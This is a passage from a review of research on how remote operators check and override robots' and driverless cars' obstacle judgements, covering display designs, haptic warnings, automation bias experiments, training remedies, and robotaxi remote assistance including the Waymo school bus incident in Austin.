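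After that, the recommendation cut the time spent entering a manoeuvre by between 46% and 70%, partly because the software had already filled in the autopilot settings and the pilot only had to send them. Total response time fell by about a third, but with nine pilots this was not significant (p = 0.10). The vector planner produced the longest total times, perhaps because pilots spent time trying out different headings. It still seems to have helped pilots choose better manoeuvres in Mueller and colleagues' later simulation, so speed alone is a poor measure of a display. Rorie and Fern also note that a quick response can be ineffective.

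Their pilots followed the recommendation 70% of the time. Compliance was much higher in Monk and Roberts's *Maintain and Regain Well Clear*, where ten pilots followed the software's advice in 359 of 365 cases (98%). The software gave advice only after a loss of separation had become unavoidable. Its bands then all turned red, and it recommended a turn, a climb or a descent. Showing a range of headings with a green wedge or only the direction with an arrow made no significant difference. Pilots responded in 9.2 seconds with the wedge and 9.3 with the arrow.

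Following advice almost every time is sensible in an emergency if the advice is good, but a robot operator who did so would also follow advice to swerve around a false obstacle. A recommendation that the operator can accept with one click saves the most time when the operator doesn't check it, so designers should be more cautious about offering such recommendations where the detector is often wrong.

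In the same experiment, Monk and Roberts tested whether a display should mark safe headings in green as well as dangerous ones in yellow and red. Pilots began responding after an average of 5 seconds without the green bands and 6 seconds with them. Total response times did not differ significantly, and each group lost separation only once in the ordinary encounters. Only five pilots used each version, and the analysis appears to treat their roughly 280 responses as independent, which makes the one-second difference look more certain than it is. Monk and Roberts suggest that pilots notice a coloured band sooner on a blank scale than on a green one.

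Bands could also work for ground robots, for example as coloured sectors around a robot in an open warehouse. Before the robot stalled, the operator would see which directions the controller would block. Bands would help less on a one-lane road, because steam across the lane would turn every forward direction red. The pilots in these simulations had much more time than most robot operators. NASA's corrective alert came as much as 75 seconds before a loss of separation, and a vehicle moving at 10 m/s covers 750 m in that time.

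### Warnings through touch

A force on the joystick can warn an operator who is looking elsewhere. In the usual design, each obstacle produces a repulsive force that grows as the robot gets closer or approaches faster. As with haptic steering, the operator can override it by pushing harder. The force becomes a nuisance when the robot has to approach something, such as a shelf to pick up an item.

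*Attentiveness Map Estimation for Haptic Teleoperation of Mobile Robot Obstacle Avoidance* (2022) describes a system that weakens the force if the operator has probably noticed the obstacle already. Ten times a second, the software does the following:

1. It scores each part of the camera picture by how much it stands out in colour, brightness and orientation, and by how close it is.
2. It transfers the scores to a map of the floor with cells 2 cm across.
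3. For each visible cell, it raises an attention estimate A towards 1, faster for conspicuous objects than for dull ones.
4. For cells that have gone out of view, it lowers A exponentially, to represent forgetting.
5. It reduces the force from each obstacle in proportion to A.

The last step amounts to

F_felt = F(1 − γA),

where F is the ordinary force and γ, which is less than 1, ensures that some force always remains. With γ = 0.5, an obstacle that the operator has fully noticed pushes back half as hard. If A decayed by 10% per second, it would fall to about 0.35 ten seconds after the obstacle left the picture, and the force would recover to about 83% of its full strength. A robot backing into chairs behind it would therefore still meet strong resistance.

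Twenty-one people tested the system on a simulated wheeled robot. They drove it through a hallway and a warehouse, stopping for 15 seconds beside each of three obstacles as if to do a job there. Each person completed four runs with the weakened force, four with the full force, and four with no obstacle force.

| Average per run | Weakened force | Full force | No obstacle force |
|---|---|---|---|
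| Collisions | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.81 |
| Time | 162 s | 182 s | 168 s |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 36.8 | 45.5 | 34.7 |

Both kinds of obstacle force significantly reduced collisions. Participants needed significantly less time and effort with the weakened force than with the full force, and neither measure differed significantly between the weakened force and no force. The weakened force therefore reduced collisions without making participants struggle against the joystick when they meant to approach an obstacle.

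However, the software estimates attention from the picture, not from the operator's eyes. A brightly coloured box in the middle of the screen would get a high estimate even if the operator was reading a message on another monitor. The force would then be weakest for an obstacle in plain view that the operator had overlooked, although a warning ought to prevent such oversights. The paper suggests that an eye tracker could replace the estimate, but people can look directly at a hazard without recognising it. If the software mistook a cloud of steam for an obstacle, the weaker force would help, because an operator studying the steam would feel less resistance when driving on.

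Electrical muscle stimulation moves the operator's arm instead of moving the joystick. In *Electrifying Obstacle Avoidance*, Shahu, Kassem and colleagues attached electrodes to the upper arms of nine people controlling a robot arm in virtual reality. The robot had to scan boxes of different heights on a conveyor belt without hitting them or a low ceiling. A small current through the biceps nudged the person's forearm up, and one through the triceps nudged it down. Other runs used a voice saying "up" or "down", the voice and stimulation together, or no cue.

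In Shahu and colleagues' study, participants rated the muscle cues as more practical and more enjoyable than no cues, though two of the nine reported discomfort. The cues made no significant difference to the number of collisions (p = 0.86), the time spent in collision (p = 0.79), scanning errors (p = 0.19) or workload (p = 0.52). These results don't support the paper's conclusion that the cues led to fewer collisions. With so few participants, the study could have missed a real benefit, and practice during the experiment also affected the results.

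An operator who feels a nudge learns which way to move but not what the software detected, so a wrong nudge is hard to recognise. Operators react to a nudge so quickly that the arm may start to move before they have looked.

### Confidence and explanations

A confidence score can mislead operators even if it is accurate on average. Suppose a detector shows "90%" for 100 obstacle stops, and 90 of them are for real obstacles. If 79 of the 80 stops in dry air were correct, but only 11 of the 20 in steam, then the detector was right just 55% of the time in steam. Designers often propose showing the score so that operators can tell doubtful detections from reliable ones, but here the operator would trust it too much in steam, where detections are less reliable.

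A correct score might not change the decision either. Under the expected-cost rule, an operator who needs the chance of a real obstacle to be below 1% should leave the robot stopped whether the screen shows 90% or 55%. If the detector stops the robot only for scores above 30%, the operator would never see a score low enough to justify overriding the stop. The operator would need separate evidence, such as a clear view of the road through the steam.

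Low scores might be more useful when the operator overrides the AI to avoid an object. A display could faintly outline objects that scored 5%, too low for the controller to stop. If the score is accurate, it is enough to justify stopping under the same rule, or at least looking more closely. But this would be another way of lowering the alarm threshold and would bring more false alarms. The three-level alerts that Wickens and Colcombe tested, which also separated doubtful conflicts from probable ones, brought no overall benefit.

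An explanation is more likely to help if the operator can check it. When the robot has stopped, the message "Obstacle ahead" adds no useful information. "Camera and lidar detect an object, radar does not" suggests steam or some other thin material, so the operator knows what to look for. Feiler and Diermeyer's display provides this kind of evidence without words by overlaying the lidar points and occupied cells on the video.

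A test of a display can easily end up measuring trust, as a recent study of aircraft displays shows. In *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems*, Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues (2026) asked nine professional remote pilots to compare two kinds of guidance. One marked headings to avoid with yellow bands. The other drew a recommended route around the other aircraft, along with that aircraft's own route and the planned distance between them, so the pilot could see the reason for the advice. The pilots gave the route display significantly higher scores for trust and competence and a significantly lower score for perceived risk. Eight of the nine preferred it, and the ninth had no preference.

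The pilots watched videos instead of flying. A simulated pilot in the videos followed the guidance within a second, whereas pilots in an earlier simulation took about 17 seconds on average. With the bands, the simulated pilot kept turning to the nearest permitted heading and back again, and in one of the two scenarios it never got past the other aircraft. A human pilot might have used the bands better. Both systems kept the aircraft safely apart in every video, so the higher trust scores do not show whether pilots would have noticed a bad route.

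An experiment testing whether explanations help operators reject wrong judgements would have to include wrong judgements and count how many operators overrode them with and without the explanation. It would also have to count how often operators overrode correct judgements, because an explanation that made them doubt everything would get more robots moving again after they wrongly stopped for steam, but would also cause more collisions with real barriers. The route display has a further limitation for ground robots because it requires the other aircraft's intended route, and pedestrians and deer don't transmit one.

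### Choosing a display

The best-supported choice is to show continuously which directions are dangerous, and to show this where the operator enters commands. Band displays led to fewer losses of separation in NASA's simulations. *UAS Pilot Evaluations of Suggestive Guidance on Detect-and-Avoid Displays* (Monk and Roberts) reports that pilots also clearly preferred them to a display without guidance. A moderate force on the joystick has similar support, since it reduced collisions by about two thirds in the simulated robot study. Evidence also supports drawing boxes around other road users in fog, provided the detector finds nearly all of those road users.

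The evidence for the Free Corridor consists of its geometry and tests of the braking system. It is still a sensible choice for a robot that often stops for false obstacles, because its accuracy does not depend on the detector. The only evidence for muscle stimulation so far is ratings, and adding a warning sign to a box did not improve even those. There is more evidence for the recommended route. Stroeve and colleagues cite earlier computer simulations in which it kept the aircraft well clear of each other in every encounter. The band system used for comparison failed to do so in 25% of runs and added nine times as much flight distance. Those simulations involved no human pilots, so they do not show how well people would use either display.

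Operators' ratings are a particularly weak basis for choosing a display that should help them disagree with the controller. An operator who accepts every wrong detection may rate the display highly because the job is easy. For a robot that encounters steam every day, the designer should start with clear video, the predicted path and thin outlines around the detections. The designer should add a recommended action only after testing what operators do when the recommendation is wrong.

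## When automation bias makes an override fail

An operator can accept a wrong obstacle judgement even with a clear picture, a good display and full authority over the robot. Automation bias is one possible reason. In other cases, the camera view may be poor, or the object may be one that anybody would misjudge. Each cause needs a different remedy, so researchers have to separate automation bias from ordinary human error.

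### Measuring automation bias

The usual method is to give one group of people an aid that is sometimes wrong, give another group no aid, and compare their errors on the same events. If e_aid is the error rate when the aid is wrong and e_0 is the rate without an aid, the effect of the aid is

B = e_aid − e_0.

Suppose 30 out of 100 operators fail to notice a kerb that the controller has missed. If 25 would have missed it without any controller, automation bias accounts for only five of the 30 failures. In that case, a better camera would help more than a warning about relying on the controller.

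The unaided group also shows whether operators could have used the contradicting evidence: if nearly everyone without a controller notices the kerb in the same video, operators with one could have noticed it too. A test of commission errors could work the same way. One group would watch a clip of thin steam on a clear road with the controller's box and the message "obstacle", and another would watch the same clip without them. The difference in how many people leave the robot standing would be the effect of the controller's judgement.

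A large B does not prove that anyone was careless. If a check costs k, and a judgement that is wrong with probability q does harm H when nobody corrects it, checking pays only if

qH > k.

If a controller is wrong in 12% of cases, its operator should check its judgement whenever missing an error would be more than about eight times as bad as making a check. If the controller is wrong in 0.1% of cases, missing an error would have to be more than 1,000 times as bad.

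### The founding experiment

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) used this method in a simulated flight task. Skitka gives the fullest account in *Automation*, a final report for NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events over eight runs, each lasting just over eight minutes.

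Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave the wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

| Average | Without aid | With aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, out of 6 events the aid did not announce | 0.18 (3%) | 2.44 (41%) |
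| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | – | 3.92 (65%) |
| Correct responses to the 88 other events | 71.85 (82%) | 83.03 (94%) |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 83.68 | 88.67 |

The aid raised the rate of omission errors by 38 percentage points. Commission errors were even more common. Only one of the 39 students in that analysis followed none of the six wrong instructions, and nine followed all of them.

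The 3% probably makes unaided people look better than they were. Any response to one of the six unannounced events counted as noticing it, even if the student pressed the wrong button, whereas the other 88 events required the correct response. Both groups were scored the same way, so the comparison between them is still fair. Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on those six events as 65%, but her averages imply 59%.

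Over all 100 events in the 1999 paper, students with the aid did significantly better than those without it. The abstract says that participants without the aid outperformed those with it, but that is true only of the twelve events on which the aid failed. Aided students gave about six fewer correct responses on those twelve and about 11 more on the rest. The aid was therefore worth having only if a mistake on one of the twelve was less than about 1.8 times as bad as an ordinary mistake. Missing a pedestrian is far more than 1.8 times as bad as stopping needlessly.

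The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was actually 94%. Nearly all of them also remembered that the gauges were more accurate. Telling robot operators how often their detector is wrong may therefore change their behaviour very little.

Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. Skitka also writes that the students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and calls the overall pattern somewhat contradictory. But in her table, errors correlate negatively with students' estimates of the share of events on which the aid *failed*. Unless she reversed the estimates before the analysis, the students who expected more failures made fewer errors, which removes the contradiction.

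The omission result applies fairly well to a controller that misses a kerb. In both cases the operator is busy, the evidence is on the screen and no alert directs attention to it. The commission result applies less well, because students in the experiment received wrong instructions to press a button, whereas a false obstacle gives the operator a reason to do nothing. Skitka recognised that some people may prefer acting to not acting, and designed later scenario studies to test this. If they do, the preference would increase commission errors in her flight task but would encourage a robot operator to override a stop.

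The flight task also gave students a perfectly reliable source to check, which a remote operator's camera picture seldom is. A missed gauge returned to normal by itself after ten seconds, so the students had less reason to be careful than someone supervising a vehicle near pedestrians.

### How attention produces the error

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and explained the findings mainly in terms of attention. When several tasks compete for attention, people shift it away from whatever the automation appears to be handling. According to the review, this happens to experts as well as beginners and to teams as well as individuals, and neither simple practice nor instructions reliably prevent it.

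An operator whose robot has stopped for steam can make several mistakes. They may never look at the road behind the steam. They may look at it while thinking about another robot and not notice that it is clear. Or they may see a clear road and conclude that the lidar must have found something they cannot see. Skitka similarly distinguishes people who fail to look for other evidence from people who notice it but give it less weight than the automated advice.

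Enlarging the camera picture might help an operator who never looked at it, but not one who saw the clear road and deferred to the lidar. That operator needs to learn that lidar often registers steam as a solid object. An eye tracker can identify the operators who did not look, but a researcher would also have to ask the others what they saw to tell them apart.

Habit makes automation bias worse, because each time an operator accepts the AI's judgement without checking it and sees no trouble, they have a little more reason to skip the next check.

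### Evidence from robots

Experiments with robots have mostly measured trust and the choice between manual and automatic control. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) had participants handle a robot in difficult scenarios that forced them to use its autonomy. The robot became less reliable at different points in different runs. These drops affected participants' trust, how often and when they switched control modes, and how well they thought they had done. Trust depended more on the participants' own actions than on the robot's performance.

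Yanco, in *Designing Robots for Humans*, describes related experiments in which operators had to follow the correct path, avoid hitting things, finish quickly and perform secondary tasks, with pay that depended on their performance. In a version with twelve participants and changing reliability, drops in reliability early in the run affected trust during the run differently from drops in the middle or at the end. A questionnaire after the run can miss this difference.

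Another sixteen people received feedback through on-screen indicators. Feedback improved their choice of control mode without changing their trust, but it increased their workload and made them switch modes more often. Yanco recommends giving feedback only when the robot is failing. If these sixteen people were compared with the earlier twelve, age may explain part of the result, since the groups' average ages were 22 and 37.

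The recommendation is also hard to apply to obstacle judgements, because the software would first have to detect its own failure, which it cannot do when the detector reports a wrong judgement with high confidence.

Taking over from an unreliable robot is close to overriding an obstacle judgement, and these experiments show that operators respond when reliability changes. But the published results cover trust and switching. They do not measure automation bias in the strict sense, that is, how often an operator accepted a particular wrong judgement while contradicting evidence was on the screen. Unreliable driving is also often visible, for example when a robot turns the wrong way, whereas a robot that has stopped for steam looks the same as one that has stopped for a person behind the steam.

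*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016) tested whether people would follow a robot in a simulated emergency. Participants first followed a guide robot to a meeting room, and for half of them it navigated badly. The researchers then used smoke and a fire alarm to simulate an emergency, and the robot pointed to an exit. All 26 participants followed it, including those who had just seen it perform poorly. In exploratory follow-ups, the robot directed people to a dark room with no visible exit, and most still did not leave the way they had come in.

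This is strong evidence that people sometimes keep following a robot after one bad experience with it. It applies only partly to remote operators, who sit in a control room and are in no danger. The participants may also have assumed that an emergency robot had information about the fire that they lacked. An operator can make the same assumption about a lidar reading, but a trained one should know what the sensor measures.

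*The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette and Wagner, 2015) found a significant loss of trust after a single failure in a navigation task. Together with the evacuation result, this suggests that an operator's stated trust can be a poor predictor of what they will do, as it was for the students who followed an aid they considered unreliable.

### Conditions that make failure more likely

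In the founding experiment, the aid failed about once every five or six minutes. An operator who handles 40 requests a day from a controller that is wrong once in 1,000 cases would meet a wrong judgement only once every 25 working days on average. No published experiment appears to have tested obstacle overrides with failures this rare, partly because each participant would need thousands of trials.

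Attention probably declines as failures become rarer, but this does not make a more reliable controller worse. If an aid misses 6% of events and people overlook 41% of those, about 2.5% of events go unnoticed. If it misses only 0.1% and people overlook all of them, 0.1% go unnoticed. In the second case the operator is useless as a backup, but the system is still much safer. The danger is that a designer counts on the operator to catch a large share of the remaining failures.

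**High workload.** The clearest test is the drone experiment by Wickens and colleagues, in which imperfect alerts led to worse detection than no alerts only when the pilots were busy. The students in the founding experiment were busy throughout, so it does not show what they would have done with nothing else to attend to. But Skitka found that those who considered the task easy made more commission errors, which suggests that people can make these errors without feeling overloaded.

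An operator who supervises more robots gets more requests and has less time for each. The Karlsruhe participants took about 28 seconds to classify an obstacle. At that rate, ten robots that each ask for help once every five minutes would occupy the operator for about 280 of every 300 seconds. Requests do not arrive evenly, so a queue would often form, and the fastest way to clear it is to agree with whatever the controller reports. The experiments with two or four vehicles described earlier show that the type of error affects operators' performance. No published experiment seems to measure how the acceptance of wrong obstacle judgements grows with the number of robots.

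In the evacuation experiment, almost all participants obeyed the robot in an urgent situation, but the experiment did not test whether having less time made them more likely to obey. An experiment on obstacle overrides would have to vary the time operators have while giving them the same evidence. It would also have to give them enough time to check the robot's judgement, because a mistake they had no time to catch would not count as automation bias.

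An operator who sees only the controller's map has no independent evidence. A mixed display is more deceptive because it may show a camera picture of a cloud of steam, a detection box that software drew from that picture, and a lidar return from the same cloud. An operator may count these as three pieces of evidence for a solid object, although the cloud produced all of them. In the founding experiment on automation bias, students followed the aid 65% of the time when it was wrong, even though they had separate gauges that were always correct. These conditions were unusually favourable for catching the aid's errors. No experiment appears to have varied how much of a robot operator's evidence came from the controller's own sensors.

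A stopped robot might send its operator a leading question. "Is this steam?" invites the operator to confirm steam, while "What is in front of the vehicle?" makes them identify the object. "Can vehicle proceed?", the question used in the remote-assistance workplace described earlier, calls for a decision but not a description of what the operator has seen. Researchers could test these wordings by showing several groups the same videos with a different question for each group, but there appears to be no published experiment of this kind on obstacle overrides. The remote assistant's wrong answer in Austin shows how much can depend on one reply, but not that the wording of a question causes mistakes.

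An override can fail when the robot proceeds unless the operator objects. In the system by Le Large and colleagues, the car stays where it is until the operator approves a path, so an inattentive operator causes a delay. If the car instead announced "object classified as steam, proceeding in 10 seconds" and drove on unless the operator objected, an operator busy with another robot would let it proceed without making any decision, even if the object was a barrier. No experiment seems to compare these defaults in obstacle overrides. Still, wrongly driving on usually does more harm than wrongly stopping, which is a good reason to make stopping the default except where a stationary vehicle is itself in danger, such as on a railway crossing.

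### Overriding a sound judgement

Operators also make the opposite mistake of overriding a controller that is right. In experiments described earlier, students who received many false alarms rejected some true ones, and drivers with a weak steering motor resisted correct manoeuvres. Feng and colleagues note that operators may override a robot's warnings based on their own experience, or reject ground that looks uncertain to them but that the robot has correctly classed as passable.

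Some of these overrides are reasonable given what the operator could see. For example, a radar may detect a person behind steam when the camera shows only steam, and an operator who reads the camera image correctly may still send the robot towards the person. Other overrides happen because the operator misreads the display. Feng and colleagues propose measuring how often an operator correctly interprets the robot's judgement. If operators understand 45 out of 50 displays, the score is 0.9, and some of their disagreements with the robot will come from misreading the display.

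The timing of a failure may also matter. Suppose a detector is wrong once in its first ten judgements. If the error comes last, the operator sees a perfect record until then. If it comes first, the detector's accuracy is 0% after one judgement, 50% after two and 80% after five, before reaching the same 90% after ten. An operator who relied on this running record would reject sound judgements early in the shift. This could be one reason why early drops in reliability affected trust differently in the experiments Yanco describes, though she does not test that explanation.

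A remedy for automation bias can easily increase unwarranted overrides. Take 1,000 stops, of which 800 are for false obstacles and 200 for real ones, with invented error rates:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False obstacles accepted | 240 of 800 (30%) | 120 of 800 (15%) |
| Real obstacles cleared | 4 of 200 (2%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |

The training has halved the commission errors and freed 120 robots that had stopped needlessly, but it has also caused six more collisions. It therefore does more harm than good if one collision is worse than 20 needless stops. A study that counted only how often operators accepted wrong judgements would report the training as a success.

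### Training and prompts

In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, who did the same flight task alone or in pairs. One group learned that they *could* check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and another that they *must*. A third group also learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to prevent them. For half of the participants, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction.

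| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Could check | 3.84 (64%) |
| Must check | 3.31 (55%) |
| Must check, with an explanation of automation bias | 2.59 (43%) |

Explaining automation bias to people cut commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary training. Neither requiring people to check nor showing them a "Verify" prompt made a significant difference. An operator who has seen "Are you sure the path is clear?" a hundred times may find it just as easy to ignore.

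None of the training reduced omission errors, which is a serious limitation for mobile robots because these errors are more likely to end in a collision. Such training is cheap and worth giving, but it mainly corrects the less dangerous mistake. Skitka also does not report how often trained students rejected *correct* instructions, so it is unclear whether they became better judges or just more sceptical.

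Skitka's students only heard about the errors, so training that lets operators experience failures is a different remedy. An instructor could use recordings in which the controller stops for steam, misses a kerb or correctly detects a person the operator can barely see. The evacuation experiment is a reason for caution, because people followed the robot even though it had recently failed. But that failure was in ordinary navigation, and nobody explained what had caused it or when to expect another.

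### Looking before seeing the verdict

An interface could show the raw camera picture for a few seconds before adding the controller's boxes and labels, so that the operator forms an opinion first. No published study appears to have tested this for obstacle overrides. The delay is feasible when the robot is stationary, but not when it is about to hit something. A classification took 28 seconds in Karlsruhe, so a five-second wait would add about 18%.

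The method has a weakness in teleoperation that it does not have when a computer reads an X-ray. When a robot stops and asks for help, the stop itself reveals that its controller has reported an obstacle, even if the interface hides what and where the obstacle is. A control room could make the stop less informative by mixing in recorded scenes from robots that stopped for other reasons, such as a weak connection. However, operators would then spend time on scenes where no robot needed them, which is hard to justify when other robots are waiting.

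Hiding the boxes also removes the help they give in fog, so the interface should show them before the operator makes a final decision. If the controller's judgement then differs from the operator's first answer, the interface should keep both on the screen while the operator looks again. Replacing the first answer with the controller's judgement would bring back the original problem.

### Giving a reason

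An operator who must give a reason for each decision has to think about the evidence at least briefly. No experiment seems to have tested whether this reduces automation bias in obstacle overrides, but a study of airline pilots points to a problem. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots fly simulated flights in cockpits with electronic displays, where they could make omission and commission errors. When the pilots later described their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

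A remote operator could likewise write "clear road visible behind steam" because they expected to see it, and the record would look like evidence of a proper check. If the operator had to mark the visible road on the picture, it would be harder to rely on expectation, and a supervisor could verify the mark afterwards. Marking would take a few seconds per request, and it would be less useful if tired operators began to mark the same spot every time.

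An interface should ask the operator for a reason both when they accept a stop and when they override one. If only overrides require a reason, accepting the controller's judgement is easier, and the requirement encourages the automation bias it was meant to reduce.

### A second operator

In Skitka's second experiment, participants missed an average of 31% of the events that an aid failed to report, and pairs did no better than individuals. If the two people in a pair had worked independently, both should have missed the same event only about 10% of the time. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology* that teams were also as likely as people working alone to make commission errors, in which they followed instructions that other information contradicted.

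One explanation is that people make less effort when someone else shares the task. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. The setup of her own experiment may also have contributed, because the second person had 75 multiplication problems to solve and both people looked at the same screen with the same instructions from the aid.

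A second operator in another room, who saw the raw scene and did not know the first operator's answer, would be more independent than one sitting beside the first. This arrangement would be the better one to test, but it would at least double the labour for each decision. A company could reserve it for cases where an error would do the most harm, such as clearing an obstacle near a school. It would not help with missed obstacles, because without an alert nobody would call the second operator.

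### Accountability

Mosier and colleagues also made some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect on errors. Afterwards, however, they found that pilots who *felt* accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. The correlations between offloading responsibility and errors in the founding experiment are consistent with this.

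Neither result shows that feeling responsible makes people check better. Careful people may both check more and feel more responsible. An employer also cannot easily create that feeling by announcing that it will hold operators to account, which was the approach used in the pilot study.

Accountability can distort decisions too. An operator who faces an inquiry after a collision but gets no feedback about robots left standing has a strong incentive to accept a doubtful stop. To avoid this, an employer would have to review needless stops as well as collisions, and judge each decision by what the operator could see at the time.

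Such reviews need many cases. An operator who wrongly clears 5% of real obstacles has a 60% chance of making no mistake in ten recorded test scenes, because 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. A 95% chance of catching at least one such mistake requires 59 scenes, or 299 if the error rate is 1%. An employer could spread these scenes over several months and mix them with ordinary requests, as long as operators know the tests exist and no moving robot has to wait for an answer.

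## What robotaxi services and regulators have chosen

At most robotaxi companies, a person in a control centre may advise the car, but the car's software decides whether to act on the advice. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, asked seven companies that run driverless vehicles how their remote staff work, and all seven replied by letter. One of the seven, Aurora, runs trucks. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that an Aurora truck acts on a suggestion only when it can find a safe way to do so.

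### How a car asks for help

In Waymo's reply, its head of operations described the process in the most detail:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request to a pool of remote agents. It may do this even when it could confidently go on alone.
2. The system assigns an agent who has passed the certification for that kind of request.
3. The car stays in control and keeps making its own decisions. In the vast majority of cases it resolves the question before the agent answers.
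4. Otherwise, the agent gives a piece of information or suggests a path.
5. The car checks the suggestion against current conditions and can reject or delay it, for example because a cyclist is about to cross the suggested path.
6. The agent returns to the pool and waits for a request from another car.

The other companies described similar arrangements, except for Tesla.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Who has the last word, according to the company |
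|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | The car |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | The car |
| May Mobility | Approve a choice the car proposes, or suggest one | The car, which can reject, adjust or delay it |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | The car |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | The car |
| Aurora | Give information or advice | The truck |
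| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car, or drive it at up to 10 mph | The car grants direct control, and the operator then drives within set limits |

Motional said in its reply that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. It attributes the drop to cars that are better at changing lanes and avoiding things. Motional gave no totals, so the number of cases may not have fallen. If the car detects an object in its planned path, it will not proceed, whatever the remote agent suggests. A car that still mistook steam for a solid object would therefore stay where it was, and Motional might have to send someone to retrieve it.

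Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for more than 400,000 paid trips a week. That leaves at most about 1.8 minutes of agent time per trip, or fewer than four answers if each took the 28 seconds the Karlsruhe participants needed. Waymo says agents answer in seconds on average, and it assesses them on correctness and handling time. Rewarding speed carries some risk, since quicker decisions were associated with more collisions in the foggy left-turn experiment.

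Nobody outside the companies can check how heavily the cars depend on these answers. Senator Edward J. Markey's office reported in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene.

### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 in the morning, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required other drivers to wait. It was a clear, dry day. The following sequence comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board:

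1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, this time travelling in the same direction as the Waymo.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

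Nobody was hurt. The car had stopped correctly, but it started moving again because the agent gave a wrong answer to a question about a bus. That answer was a wrong override to proceed, although the agent may not have thought of it as an override.

Markey's staff argue that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The doubt is reasonable, but the assurance covers unsafe paths, which Waymo designed its cars to reject. The lane past the bus may well have been empty, and if so, a collision check would have found no problem with it. Passing was illegal and dangerous because of the bus's signals, and the car's query was about those signals.

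A car could still weigh the answer against its own evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that the car puts the chance of active signals at 90%, and that agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.02)/(0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16.

If wrongly passing the bus is 99 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should go only when the chance that passing is wrong is below 1%, so it should keep waiting after one "No". A second "No" from an agent who judged the scene independently would lower the chance to about 0.4%. Even if the car had started at 50%, one "No" would lower the chance only to 2%, so the car should still wait. The NTSB has not published what the car's software estimated or how it used the agent's answer.

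### What caused the wrong answer

No published evidence shows that automation bias was the cause. The car had stopped and sent the agent a question about a school bus, so an agent who deferred to the car would more likely have answered "Yes". The wording of the question may have affected the answer, but the NTSB does not explain why the agent gave it.

Other possible explanations are that the agent had a poor view of the lights, misread "active signals", or hurried. Four other vehicles had passed the bus by then, and if the agent saw any of them, they could have inferred that the bus was not loading. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need the pictures the agent saw, the time the agent took, and ideally the answers of other people who looked at the same pictures without the prompt.

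Markey's staff ask whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection delivered outdated information. Both explanations are less likely because the agent was in the US. Waymo's agents without US licences work in the Philippines, and its median one-way delay for US centres is about 150 milliseconds. Unless the connection was far worse than usual that morning, a picture delayed by that much would still have shown the stop arm, which stayed out for the whole episode.

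The NTSB is still investigating and has not determined a probable cause. Its inquiry also covers other Waymo cars that passed school buses in Austin, including one on 14 January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports a further case, on 25 March. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

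### The separate question of the software fix

Waymo had already recalled its software over a defect involving school buses. Unlike the agent's mistake, this defect could occur without a human answer. According to the recall papers quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, a car yielding to a bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. Waymo updated the cars in November 2025 and announced the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, in December.

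Later in 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the school bus violations happened after Waymo said it had finished the fix. NHTSA wants to know whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

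The query is about the software remedy, while the NTSB is investigating individual events and their causes. Even a perfect remedy for the recalled defect would not stop an agent from wrongly answering "No", and a finding that the remedy failed would not explain why the agent in Michigan did so.

### Crashes under remote driving

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that lets remote staff drive a car on the road. Tesla says in its reply that they do so only after every other intervention has failed. The operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits its speed to 10 mph.

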